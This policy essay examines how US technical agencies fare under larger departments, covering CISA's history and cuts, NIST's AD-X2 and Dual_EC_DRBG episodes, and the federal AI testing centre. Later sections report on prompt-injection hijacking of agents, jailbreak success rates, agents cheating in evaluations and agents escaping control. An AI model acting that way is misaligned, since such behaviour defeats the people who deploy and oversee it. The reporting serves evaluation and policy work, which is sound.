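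In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Coast Guard was using its ships, boats and aircraft. The hours spent on port security had risen more than tenfold since before the September 11 attacks, while the hours on most older missions had fallen. Results in the older missions were mostly stable or better, but they may not reflect neglect of work such as preventing spills, where the effects take years to show. These findings support only part of the argument in *Crisis Bureaucracy*. Effort did move away from the older duties, but the Coast Guard had started guarding ports while it still belonged to the Transportation Department, and would probably have kept doing so there.

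FEMA did worse inside the department. It had been an independent agency whose director dealt directly with the president, but the department put a secretary above the director and gave some of FEMA's preparedness work to other offices. A policy comment from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, describes extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping congressional oversight. Hurricane Katrina killed well over a thousand people in August 2005, and the federal response was slow and confused. The following year Congress kept FEMA in the department but returned its preparedness work and limited the secretary's power to take functions away from it.

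GAO had warned that even simpler mergers of large organisations take five to seven years to work properly. Homeland Security took longer. It did not get a clean audit opinion on its full accounts until fiscal 2013, and GAO still had part of the department's management on its list of high-risk government programmes 20 years after the department opened.

### "The comms guy"

The National Protection and Programs Directorate, created in 2007, was responsible for cyber defence within Homeland Security. It also protected physical infrastructure from terrorists, guarded federal buildings and ran a biometric identity service. Its head, Suzanne Spaulding, complained in an interview that the name "tells you nothing about what we do" (Boyd, 2016, *Undersecretary Spaulding on why NPPD needs a new name*).

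She also had a practical complaint. The directorate had started with about 500 people who supported headquarters. By 2016 it had more than 3,000 federal employees and 15,000 contractors, many of them building guards, across the country. But the department still classed it as part of headquarters, so its field staff relied on headquarters for IT support, which headquarters had neither the money nor the equipment to provide. As an "operational component", like the Coast Guard, the directorate could take on more of this work and sign its own contracts.

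Christopher Krebs, who was running the directorate in October 2017, told a House subcommittee that he had visited Puerto Rico after a hurricane and explained to local officials how his staff were helping to restore mobile phone service. One of the officials then told a press conference that she had met FEMA, the airport security agency, the Coast Guard and "the comms guy". Nextgov's *DHS Forms Election Security Task Force* (2017), which recounts this story, also reports that only 76% of the department's cyber jobs were filled. A top-secret clearance for a new recruit took 224 days on average, which Jeanette Manfra, who ran the cyber office, thought was quite good by government standards.

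Manfra told the House Homeland Security Committee (2017) that a name reflecting the mission was essential for recruitment. Krebs also hoped for efficiencies and clearer roles, according to *DHS Officials*, from the public-safety telecommunications group NPSTC. Neither official asked for power over companies, and the directorate said it had every authority it needed except the authority to restructure and rename itself, according to Federal News Network's *When it comes to cyber, NPPD says everyone knows it's in charge*.

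A better name might attract more applicants, but it could not shorten the wait for a clearance or raise anyone's pay. In 2014, Congress had already let the department set up a separate pay and hiring system for cyber staff, but the department did not open it until November 2021. The department had the legal authority throughout those years, so the law was not what delayed recruiting.

### What the 2018 act changed

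Congress, in the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, gave the directorate's leaders more or less what they wanted.

| Subject | Before November 2018 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | National Protection and Programs Directorate | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Head | An under secretary | A director who reports to the secretary |
| Status | Part of headquarters | Operational component |
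| Biometrics and building guards | Inside the directorate | Moved to the department's management arm |
| Federal civilian agencies | The secretary could issue binding directives | No change |
| Most companies and states | Voluntary help | Help "upon request" |

The binding directives came from a 2014 law, and they produced one of the clearest results on record. In 2015 the secretary ordered civilian agencies to patch critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet. The directorate's scans then showed more than 360 critical flaws that agencies had known about for at least 30 days and not fixed. From December 2015 the scans found fewer than 40 critical flaws at any one time, according to the officials' evidence to the House Homeland Security Committee. These are the directorate's own figures, but flaws are easy to count and the drop is large. The drop came three years before the unit became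 an agency, so it was due to the power to issue binding directives.

An order to patch software helps only after someone has found the flaw. In December 2020 CISA told agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' widely used network management software because intruders had hidden a back door in it. A private security firm had discovered the intrusion. The government's main detection system, EINSTEIN, detected known attacks, and officials had told Congress in 2017 that it would not catch everything.

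Companies could ignore CISA, and some did. One of its services let members automatically share technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses hackers were using. More than 129 agencies and companies had connected by October 2017, and officials expected the traffic to grow substantially. The department's Inspector General reported in 2024 that the volume had instead fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped sharing. A voluntary exchange is fragile because each member that leaves makes it less useful to the rest.

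Demand for other services exceeded what CISA and its predecessor could provide. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election, so many states wanted their voting systems tested that the wait may have reached nine months, a figure that a member of Congress gave at the 2017 hearing and Manfra did not dispute. CISA later ran hundreds of election training programmes and assessed the security of election offices nationwide, according to Votebeat's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025).

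Congress has since moved a little towards mandatory reporting. A 2022 law will require companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious attacks once CISA has written the detailed rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for writing it.

### Five years to settle

CISA's managers began planning the reorganisation in July 2018, before the act passed, and meant to finish by the end of 2020. GAO's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2021) found that by mid-February 2021 they had completed 37 of the 94 tasks in the final phase. They had finished all four tasks on communication and branding but none of the 19 on personnel. They had postponed many completion dates by between 60 and 822 days.

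Managers blamed the delays partly on the number of people who had to agree. Congress wanted the structure clarified, and the department's leaders and the White House budget office took longer than expected to approve it. An independent agency would have avoided only the delay caused by the department. CISA had not finished a memorandum setting out who inside the agency did what during an incident, so its staff responded to the SolarWinds intrusion without one. GAO thought such gaps might impair the response, but it did not show that they had.

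CISA set a deadline of December 2023 for the remaining tasks, five years after the act and three years later than planned. Five years is in line with GAO's rule of thumb for much bigger mergers, although this reorganization mostly rearranged people who already worked together. GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. On customer satisfaction, GAO accepted, among other things, a plan to start surveying partners in January 2025, so for most of the agency's existence nobody had systematically asked partners how satisfied they were.

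GAO interviewed representatives of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, half from government bodies and half from industry councils, and 14 of them described problems working with CISA.

| Complaint | How many made it | How many said it was new since the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear whom to contact after the changes | 7 of 16 | 5 |
| Too little say in guidance for their sector | 7 of 16 | 2 |
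| Slow replies | 5 of 16 | 4 |
| Information did not reach them | 3 of 8 government bodies | 2 |
| Too little usable intelligence | 3 of 8 industry councils | 0 |

Of these 25 complaints, 13 dated from the reorganisation. The sample is tiny, and confusion about contacts should fade as people learn the new structure. The complaint about intelligence is harder to resolve. GAO found in 2010 that fewer than a third of companies were getting useful threat warnings to even a moderate extent. A new name and office structure would not let more company staff see classified material.

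The technology chiefs of six federal agencies were mostly content with CISA, perhaps because it gave them tools as well as orders. Some emergency communications officials, whose work is CISA's third statutory job, thought cybersecurity was now getting more attention than their own work. Wilson's theory would predict this, because Congress had created CISA to make cyber defence the main job instead of a side job in a mixed directorate, and that left other work on the side.

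In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), GAO still called for urgent action on CISA's work with infrastructure companies. Money was less of a problem by then, with CISA's budget rising from about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023. Its new status may have helped it argue for more money, but the SolarWinds intrusion and a 2021 attack that shut a major fuel pipeline probably helped more. CISA remained a small part of the Department of Homeland Security. One fiscal 2026 bill gave the border agency $18.3 billion and the immigration enforcement agency $10.3 billion, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*.

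### How election work brought the agency into party conflict

The Obama administration declared election systems critical infrastructure in January 2017, which let the department give them priority. Many state officials at first resented this as federal interference. By 2020 many of them relied on the department's help, and CISA was also using a website called "Rumor Control" to answer false claims about voting.

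On 12 November 2020, nine days after the presidential election, CISA published a statement by federal, state and industry election officials that called the vote the most secure in American history. President Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, dismissed CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, on 17 November. The deputy director left the same month. The agency's specialists continued to defend the election's security. ProPublica later reported that they and FBI officials briefed Attorney General William Barr that December on whether hackers could have changed the result, and that the specialists had also given the White House research disproving many of the hacking theories.

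Critics of the agency have a better case than this episode suggests. In 2020, CISA staff also forwarded social media posts that election officials considered false to the companies that hosted them. The companies decided what to remove, but it is hard to treat a request from a department with police powers like any other. In 2021 the new director, Jen Easterly, spoke of protecting Americans' "cognitive infrastructure", a phrase with no obvious limit. House Republicans accused the agency of censorship in a 2023 report, and a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had not shown they had standing, so it never decided whether CISA had broken the law.

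Defenders reply that a false report about hacked voting machines can damage an election as much as a real hack, and that only people with the technical evidence can rebut it. They add that CISA had stopped forwarding other people's posts by the 2022 elections. Determining whether somebody had hacked the machines was within CISA's technical expertise, and its finding was correct. But forwarding posts required no knowledge of networks, and it gave opponents a reasonable objection that they could then extend to the technical findings.

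### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Within weeks of Trump's return to office, CISA put on leave ten regional election security advisers and its staff who worked on foreign disinformation, according to NPR (2025). Votebeat (2025) reported that state and local election officials asked the new homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to keep the agency's services. In April 2025 Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs. Two Democratic members of Congress later wrote in a letter that they had heard CISA staff were afraid to work with election offices. *Democratic Lawmakers Say CISA Staff Fear 'Retribution' from Trump Administration*, from Democracy Docket, an outlet aligned with their party, quotes the letter.

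The cuts soon went far beyond elections. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) described a plan to remove about 1,300 people, including half the full-time staff, and linked it to White House anger over what it saw as the suppression of conservative views. The actual losses were smaller, though *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left by August 2026. Some had resigned, and the administration was shrinking most civilian agencies at the time, so the election dispute can't account for all the departures.

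Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars from CISA's budget in 2026, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. The administration wants to cut another $707 million and end the agency's election security funding (AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*). The new cuts could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). Without new hires, that would leave the agency with fewer than half the staff it had at the start of 2025.

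CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has been trying to hire about 300 people. In September 2026, roughly 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Clearance delays were already the main explanation for empty posts in 2017, and they mean that quick staff cuts take a long time to reverse.

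The administration told ProPublica (2026) that its actions make elections fairer and more secure and keep ineligible people from voting. It has also argued that CISA should return to its core work of defending networks. That argument has some merit, because the agency had strayed far from this work in 2020. But the administration could have ended the work on false information by reassigning a few dozen people, and losing almost a third of the staff seems unlikely to help the core work.

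Nobody has measured how much harm the cuts have done. Three state election officials told NOTUS that CISA had stopped giving them election-focused support, and Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the state had benefited from the agency's wider view of threats. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the cuts had weakened help to states more generally, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to investigate. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects them to examine the cuts aggressively.

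Putting CISA outside the department would not have protected Krebs from dismissal. The president, not the secretary, dismissed him, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could just as easily remove the head of a separate agency with similar powers. The department also did not start the dispute, which arose because the agency's findings contradicted the president. A narrower remit would have helped somewhat by giving critics less to object to.

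Being part of Homeland Security has made it harder for CISA to recover its partners' trust. In NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), election officials of both parties said they were avoiding sharing voter data or security information with the federal government, for fear it could be used against them. They were concerned partly because the department's new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had voted against certifying the 2020 result. CISA's engineers may be as competent and discreet as they were in 2020, but they work for him, and under the 2018 act they can help a state only if the state asks.

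## How has testing fared inside the Commerce Department?

NIST has done technical work under a department with other priorities for much longer than CISA has. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, moved it into the new Department of Commerce and Labor two years later, and renamed it NIST in 1988. Its scientists have spent more than a century measuring companies' products for a department that exists to help companies sell them. The two aims seldom conflict, because most firms want reliable measurements, but in 1953 the bureau's director nearly lost his job when they did.

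### The battery additive

Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted mainly of two common salts, sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate. The bureau had tested battery additives since the 1920s without finding one that worked. Its staff compared batteries treated with AD-X2 to untreated ones and found no useful difference.

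Many of Ritchie's customers disagreed. Their experience was poor evidence, because they were told to recharge the battery slowly after adding the powder, and a slow recharge can revive a neglected battery by itself. But customers wrote to Congress, and more than twenty senators contacted the bureau about the product. The Senate's small business committee commissioned more tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released the results with a commentary that treated them as support for AD-X2.

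In February 1953 the Post Office, relying partly on the bureau's results, barred Ritchie's company from using the mail. The Eisenhower administration had taken office a month earlier. Its Commerce Department got the Post Office to suspend the order, and in late March the Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, told the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks, himself a manufacturer, told the Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it discounted "the play of the marketplace".

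Scientific societies and newspapers protested, and several hundred of the bureau's staff reportedly threatened to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August he kept him on permanently. That autumn the academy's committee reported that the bureau had done good work and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

Ritchie could still sell his powder, though. The Post Office dropped its order that August, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case in 1956. A separate committee, which reviewed all the bureau's work for Weeks, advised the department to take charge of non-technical policy on testing commercial products. That kept the secretary away from the measurements but gave him more say over which products the bureau measured and what it did with the results.

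Astin kept his job because the bureau had published its findings, anyone with a few batteries could repeat the tests, and scientists outside the government were willing to protest. No legal protection helped him. Weeks could defend his demand for Astin's resignation only by disputing a result that the academy could check.

### A random-number standard from the NSA

In the 2000s NIST damaged its reputation in a different way, by relying on another agency's experts. NIST writes encryption standards that federal agencies have to follow and that many companies adopt. President Reagan had given the NSA a leading role in securing sensitive civilian computers in 1984, but many legislators did not want an intelligence agency in that role. So Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards. The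 act also told the bureau to draw on the advice of the NSA, which had far more cryptographers.

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers produce them with random-number generators. A generator keeps a secret number, its state, and calculates each output from it. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later outputs, and therefore the keys.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times, which is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. The standard specified two points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, then

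output = x(sQ), with 16 bits removed

next state = x(sP)

An eavesdropper who knows a number d for which P = dQ can recover the point sQ from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying this point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state. She can check her guess against the next output and then predict everything that follows. Such a d always exists, but only the person who chose the points could be expected to know it.

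NIST had a warning before it published the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked where Q, one of the generator's points, had come from. A contractor working on the standard replied by email that the NSA had vetoed choosing the point in a way outsiders could verify, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how the points could conceal a back door, but NIST left the generator in the standard. Users could generate their own points, but a product that needed federal certification had to use the printed ones.

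In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had a programme to influence commercial encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this one. NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days and later removed it. By then the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA, according to press reports. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The generator also left users open to attackers other than American spies. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers worked out that they had replaced Q with a point of their own.

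NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, brought in seven specialists, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and reported in July 2014. The committee thought NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and needed more cryptographers of its own. NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice, but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee also wanted NIST to review its duty to consult the NSA and propose changes wherever it interfered with good standards.

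NIST's position resembled the FAA's with Boeing. It had the authority to refuse, and one of its staff had asked the right question, but it did not have enough expertise to insist on an answer. The Commerce Department's interest in promoting business played no obvious part. If anything, the scandal hurt American technology firms, because it gave their foreign customers reason to wonder what else the NSA had influenced.

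### How NIST came to house the AI centre

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it in NIST. The EA Crux Project, an online wiki, attributes the choice to NIST's technical credibility, its work on cybersecurity standards and its non-partisan reputation. It also infers from the location in Commerce that the administration wanted to balance safety against innovation. The wiki is an outside source, but its reading is plausible. In January 2023, NIST had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks after long consultation with companies. NIST also had no power to regulate, which made it easier for companies to cooperate.

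Putting testing in NIST was also quick, because a Commerce Secretary can set up an office there without a new law. But the next secretary can rename the office or change its purpose just as easily.

At first the institute published unflattering results about American products, with the developers' cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published a test of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

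The new administration was much less interested in safety. Axios (2025) reported in February that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, and that the institute's staff had not received invitations to an international AI summit in Paris. Vice President Vance said at the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, so firing them harms a fifteen-month-old office much more than an old laboratory. Any host with a newly formed unit would have had the same problem.

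Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive, because the institute did basic coordination that the whole industry needed. The administration seems to have partly agreed, since it kept the institute but changed its purpose.

### A friendlier mission and more agreements

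In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He also said the centre would make sure commercial AI remained secure.

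Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisers in March give an idea of how this worked out. They list five areas of focus for the centre:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST a part in more than 25 of its recommendations, some of them political. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

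The same slides, however, describe serious technical work. The centre built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent working in it by hiding instructions in the data. It also built a program that tries many attacks on a model and repeatedly varies the ones that come closest to succeeding, so that staff can measure how much effort a successful attack takes. NIST argues that ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because the benchmarks omit attackers who adapt. The centre also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations.

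In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, and the centre renegotiated its two agreements from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such agreements, according to NIST's slides, give the centre privileged access to models, and the centre shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the testers to jailbreak the model.

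Five large developers had agreed to testing by a tiny office that could not compel them, which is the best evidence for keeping the centre in a department that companies regard as friendly. xAI signed even though Elon Musk's companies had stayed out of the institute's consortium in 2024. But the agreements were announced a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring clearance of new models before release, so the companies may also have preferred a voluntary test to a compulsory one.

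Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Tests of Chinese models

The centre's best-known publications since it was renamed are about Chinese models. Its first large report, in September 2025, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American models. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In July 2026 it reported on GLM-5.2. According to NIST's summary, that model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than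 those of American models but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models.

The July 2026 test of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, is a good example of the work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after the model's release and before Moonshot's planned date for publishing its weights. The testers used two tasks. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets from triggering a crash to taking over the program. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to attack.

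| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Higher |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Even so, the result means that a model anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network unaided. A company's security staff could use that information straight away.

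These reports also suit the Commerce Department. When the DeepSeek report appeared, Lutnick said it showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In the model of divided effort, the two tasks help each other when the product tested is a foreign competitor's, because a bad result for DeepSeek helps OpenAI sell its products. A department that promotes American industry therefore has good reason to pay for such tests and publish them. Its interests diverge from the tester's when the faulty product is American, and the public record of such cases since 2024 is nearly empty.

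The gap also has a more innocent explanation. The centre can publish what it likes about a Chinese open-weight model, but it tests unreleased American models under confidentiality agreements. A science agency in any department would face the same trade-off between access and publication as long as access is voluntary. Both causes are probably at work, and the published record isn't enough to separate their effects.

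### The order to stop publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report from 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while officials implemented that month's executive order, which gave the NSA a central role in testing. The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. It came amid worries that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing internally.

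Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked the two officials to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that published results help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

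NIST lists several documents that the centre published after the June order. ABC News carried an Associated Press story on 8 November saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is not literally true.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Test of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Test of a Chinese model |
| After 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Test of a Chinese model |
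| October | Handling incidents in which AI agents escape control | Voluntary guidance |
| 24 November | Measuring uplift | Draft guidance |

The guidance is substantial. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, from monitoring and shutdown to notifying the government, for companies whose agents take significant actions without instruction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) appeared two weeks after the Associated Press story.

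Both accounts can be true if the halt covers only tests of American models. All three model reports since June concern Chinese models. In August, after two of them had come out, members of Congress were still asking why the centre had stopped reporting on how safely certain systems performed. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, or they may have done so after receiving Budd's letter, three weeks before the GLM-5.2 report.

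If so, the security argument for the halt is weaker than it looks. The GLM-5.2 report disclosed that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks, so a criminal could learn from it that a free model will help. NIST could answer that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway. But the administration could also have let the centre publish short summaries on American models after the developers had fixed the faults, leaving out the details an attacker would need.

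The halt probably changed less than the headlines suggested, because the centre had largely given up the work before officials stopped it. The last full report on an American model in NIST's list is the o1 test from December 2024, eighteen months before the order.

### Three bosses and an argument about Anthropic

The centre has also had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to choose someone else while Burns was still joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Both accounts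 may be true, since departments often present a White House decision as their own.

Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason, according to Collins (2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*), and in November he was still doing both jobs.

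The centre played little part in the administration's most forceful intervention in AI so far, which came during Fall's brief tenure. In June Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes this as effectively a licensing regime. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's models to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, although that month's executive order gave him a role in developing the classified tests. Bessent and Cairncross then clashed over the response, because Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved and Bessent's side thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

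The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall heard a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on whom the president listened to. Although the export controls came from Commerce, being in that department did not get the centre's findings to the people making the decision.

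### Closer to the White House

The White House cited poor coordination with Commerce as the reason for its October plan to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly six months earlier, according to Reuters. That would date the arrangement to about April, the month Burns arrived and left, and two months before Cairncross helped halt the reports.

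Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics' concern about political influence is understandable, because an informal reporting line is harder for outsiders to follow than a formal one, and there may be no document showing who approved or blocked a report. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such powerful institutions would have non-partisan experts.

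The administration's complaint about coordination also has some merit. In June the testers were too far from the decision to affect it, and direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross might have helped. But much of the confusion that month was between Bessent and Cairncross, and would have existed whichever institution housed the testers. Joint management by a cabinet secretary and two White House officials could itself create coordination problems.

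On 4 October Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, and an executive order required the whole executive branch to use it, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). That presumably explains the centre's latest name. The other members named in the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

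None of those named members comes from Commerce. The force could still help the centre, since Clayton can settle interdepartmental disputes that the centre is too small to win. But it could also leave the centre's staff answering to NIST's director, the Commerce Secretary, two White House officials and, on some questions, Clayton.

### What would change if the centre left

The centre's limited funding is partly a NIST problem. ABC News puts the funding at $10 million a year and Transformer at about $15 million for 2026, and both figures are right. Congress appropriates $10 million, and a $10 million loan spread over two years adds $5 million this year. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. It also explains why one source puts UK AISI's budget at eight times the centre's and the other at almost six times. The centre can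 count on only the $10 million appropriation, because the loan will run out.

If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $15 million pays for 60 people and leaves nothing for computing. A department with a large research budget could add a few million dollars with little effect on its other work, which NIST cannot do. But Congress sets the appropriation and could raise it without moving the centre. Moving the centre would not guarantee more money, and a bill that would establish it in law within NIST would also allow it $20 million.

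A more lasting weakness is that NIST depends on the NSA and the Energy Department for classified knowledge about hacking and weapons. Dual_EC_DRBG shows what can happen when NIST cannot judge such advice for itself. The centre is better placed than NIST's cryptographers were because its staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, according to Transformer. One of them is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. The October guidance also names the NSA as a co-author. But expertise and disclosure help little with classified facts that the centre's staff cannot check.

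NIST's habits have mostly been good for testing. The centre assessed Kimi K3 in a week, so being part of a standards agency has not made its assessments slow. Its guidance takes longer. The comment period on the uplift draft lasts 90 days, while GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by only 59 days. Consultation produces guidance that companies accept, but some of it will describe models they have already replaced.

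Housing AI testing in the Commerce Department explains the promotional duties, the removal of the agreements page, and probably some of the preference for testing Chinese models over American ones. The department has also missed an opportunity. It can restrict a model through export controls and employs the people who could advise it on whether to, but it does not seem to have connected their work to those controls. The AD-X2 affair is the clearest case of harm from housing testing in the department. Weeks objected to the tests on commercial grounds, and a secretary of defence or energy would have had little reason to care about a battery powder. Nothing as dramatic has come to light about an American AI model, but a secretary today could interfere less openly than Weeks did, by leaving a report unpublished.

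The centre's worst troubles in 2026 came from the White House, whose officials helped to stop the reports, reportedly removed Burns, and drew senior staff towards themselves. They could have done the same to a testing unit in any department, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could also dismiss the head of a separate agency. The rivalry between Bessent and Cairncross would also have continued if the centre had been outside Commerce. Wherever it was housed, the centre would still have no legal right to see a model, and nobody would have to act on its findings.

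It would also keep recruiting from the companies it tests, because few other people know how to evaluate frontier models. Any appointee could therefore be suspected of favouring a former employer, or be affected by the president's quarrel with that employer, as Burns was.

Another host would be unlikely to give the centre the protection that Astin had in 1953. The academy could vindicate him because the bureau's results on AD-X2 were public and the product was on sale. Scientists outside the government cannot check a test of an unreleased American model, and if an official suppressed the results, they would not know there was anything to protest.

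## What would the NSA or the Energy Department bring as host?

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre relies on other agencies for classified knowledge of hacking and nuclear weapons. Two of them, the NSA and the Energy Department, could plausibly run AI tests themselves. The NSA already decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers, and the Energy Department owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Both have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and far more computing power than NIST, but test results could also help or harm their other work.

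### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury, the NSA's director (for the Pentagon) and CISA's director (for Homeland Security) | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST's director |
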